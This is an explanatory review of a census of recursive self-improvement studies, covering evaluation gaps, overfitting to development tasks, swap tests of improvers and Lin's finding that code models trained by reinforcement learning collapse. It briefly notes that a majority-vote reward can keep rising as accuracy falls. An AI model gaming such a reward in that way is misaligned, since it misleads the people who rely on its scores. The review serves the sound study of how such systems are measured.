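In October 2026, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and found 173, of which 153 had appeared in 2026. Excluding theory, surveys and papers without a tested loop left 114 studies. The 90 they examined are those that use the term for their own system.

A language model did most of the classification. To check it, a person independently classified a random sample, which included 22 of the 90 studies, and a third reader settled the disagreements.

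| What the study did | All 90 studies | 22 checked studies |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on tasks unused for any selection | 60% | 45% |
| Audited two or more runs of the whole loop | 22% | 14% |
| Presented a wider scope than it tested | 30% | 55% |

The third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which classification came from the person, and agreed with the person in 174 of them. The language model was wrong on about a fifth of the 900 entries in the sample. Chen, Zhu and Zheng then revised their rules and reclassified the other studies, again with AI assistance, but nobody checked most of those entries individually. The 60% is therefore probably too high. The 45% has a margin of error of about 21 points because it comes from only 22 studies.

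Many studies also don't show whether the loop was worth running. Only 33 of the 90 compared the loop with another method that had the same resources. For example, if a loop generates and tests 1,000 programs, the fair comparison may be to generate 1,000 programs with the original system and keep the best.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng counted what the papers report, so a missing test doesn't mean the system would have failed it. Their census shows how little evidence there is about whether gains recur, but it doesn't measure how often self-improvement works.

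### From large gains to none

Some of the studies that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe did compare development scores with outside results. The Mendel Gödel Machine improved much less on new tasks than on the tasks used to develop it, but it still gained a substantial 10 points on unfamiliar software problems. A rival method in the same study lost 3.4 points on one of the new benchmarks.

ECG-RSI, which reads heart traces, improved at first and then leveled off. Its gains on outside benchmarks add up to about 16.5 points if each is measured from the previous round, and most came in the first round. Scores on some of these benchmarks fell in the third round, so continuing much longer might have done harm. This resembles the saturation that Song and colleagues found, although ECG-RSI improved by a different method.

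RRSI is a method meant to stop agents from adapting too closely to their development tasks. Without its restrictions, the agent scored 92.8 on those tasks, the highest of any version tested. But it scored 40.3 on unfamiliar tasks, within a point of the original version's score.

In the study of the robot that never completed its task, people also made about two repairs to the surrounding software for every skill change the loop accepted. Someone who counted only the accepted changes would credit the loop with progress that hadn't happened and overlook those repairs.

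Selecting by an internal score can lead to real improvement. In a controlled study of agents that revise their written skills over several rounds, 9 of the 11 skills chosen on validation tasks also improved performance on a separate test.

### Does a better system mean a better improver?

Recursive self-improvement is a stronger claim than self-improvement because the system must also get better at making improvements. The *improver* is the part that proposes changes, such as the instructions an agent follows when it edits its own code. A fixed improver can produce a much better system, just as a mechanic can make a car faster without becoming a better mechanic.

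The loop's own record can't separate the two, because the system and the improver change together. Suppose an old improver adds 10 points to an early system, and a new improver later adds 4 points to the improved system:

| | Early system | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Old improver | +10 | unknown |
| New improver | unknown | +4 |

The second gain may have been smaller, 4 points instead of 10, because the later system was harder to improve, not because the improver got worse. The record doesn't include how much the new improver would have added to the early system, or the old improver to the later one. If those gains are 14 and 2 points, the new improver is better on both systems. If they are 10 and 4, the improvers are equally good.

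Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that repeating the loop doesn't solve this problem if each state of the system always comes with the same improver. Comparing systems with equal scores doesn't solve it either. In their example, two systems score zero, but any improver would add 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second, so whichever improver worked on the second would look far better.

Researchers can get the missing information from a *swap test*. They give the old and new improvers identical copies of one starting system and the same resources, then audit the results. For the systems in the table, they could have the new improver work on the early system. The result applies only to that starting system, so a general claim requires repeating the test with several.

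Of the 90 studies, 26 claim a better improver. Only four report a swap test with equal resources, and three more report one without stating whether the resources were equal. Seven compare a run in which the improver can change with a run in which it stays fixed. That comparison shows whether letting the improver change is worthwhile over a whole run, but it doesn't test the improvers from the same starting point, because the two runs soon produce different systems. Nine studies make other comparisons, and three make none.

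The few swap tests suggest that improvers can get better under some conditions. In the MetaRSI project, the updated improver added 7.2 points to a copy of the starting system, while the original added 4.9. STOP, a program that rewrites its own code for improving programs, benefited when it used GPT-4 but not when it used GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. AIDE² compared an improver discovered by its loop with one designed by people. After three runs each, the results were 0.780 and 0.782, and the researchers called the comparison inconclusive.

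A single successful swap test doesn't show that improvement is speeding up. Researchers would have to repeat the test over several generations of improver and find that the advantage keeps growing.

### Collapse with an outside grader

Training can damage a model even when an outside grader scores its work. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to write programs. Separate software ran each program and gave a reward of 1 if it worked and 0 if it didn't. In one run of the 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 updates, then fell almost to zero by update 200.

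The score fell along with the quality of the work, so it wasn't inflated here. In Lin's interpretation, training first strengthens useful habits the model already has, then narrows the model to a few brittle patterns and overwrites its broader programming skill.

The training method matters. Lin ran ten short training campaigns, each starting from the previous result, and repeated the whole sequence five times. With the same grader, the 7-billion-weight model finished with an average success rate of 11.8% using a basic form of reinforcement learning and 20.7% using GRPO, a method that compares each program's reward with those of other programs for the same problem.

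A KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, didn't prevent the decline. Over three successive campaigns, the model finished at 7%, 10% and 8% with a constant penalty, and at 6%, 75% and 22% without one. Lin concludes that the penalty does harm by tying the model to an already damaged version of itself. One sequence per setting is too little evidence to establish that, since the results without a penalty varied so widely.

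Some of the individual readings are also very noisy. Two short campaigns look completely different if judged by their final readings, but their averages are almost the same. The one that began from the model's peak started at 63% and ended at 81%, but averaged only 27%. The one that began from the collapsed model ended at 0% and averaged 24%.

Noise also exaggerates the usual decline. Lin found that success fell about 17 points from each campaign's peak to its end with both training methods. Some of this drop would appear even if the model were stable, because the peak is the highest of many noisy readings. The long fall to almost zero is harder to explain by noise, though it comes from a single run.

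The results of real tests can show when to stop, whereas a majority-vote reward can keep rising as accuracy falls. Lin tried a rule that carried forward the best version from each campaign and allowed the next campaign only three more updates than that version had needed. With this rule, the 7-billion-weight model finished at 22.2% on average over three sequences, compared with 11.8% without it. The confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Adding the rule to GRPO improved two of three sequences, but in the third the model collapsed in the final campaign.
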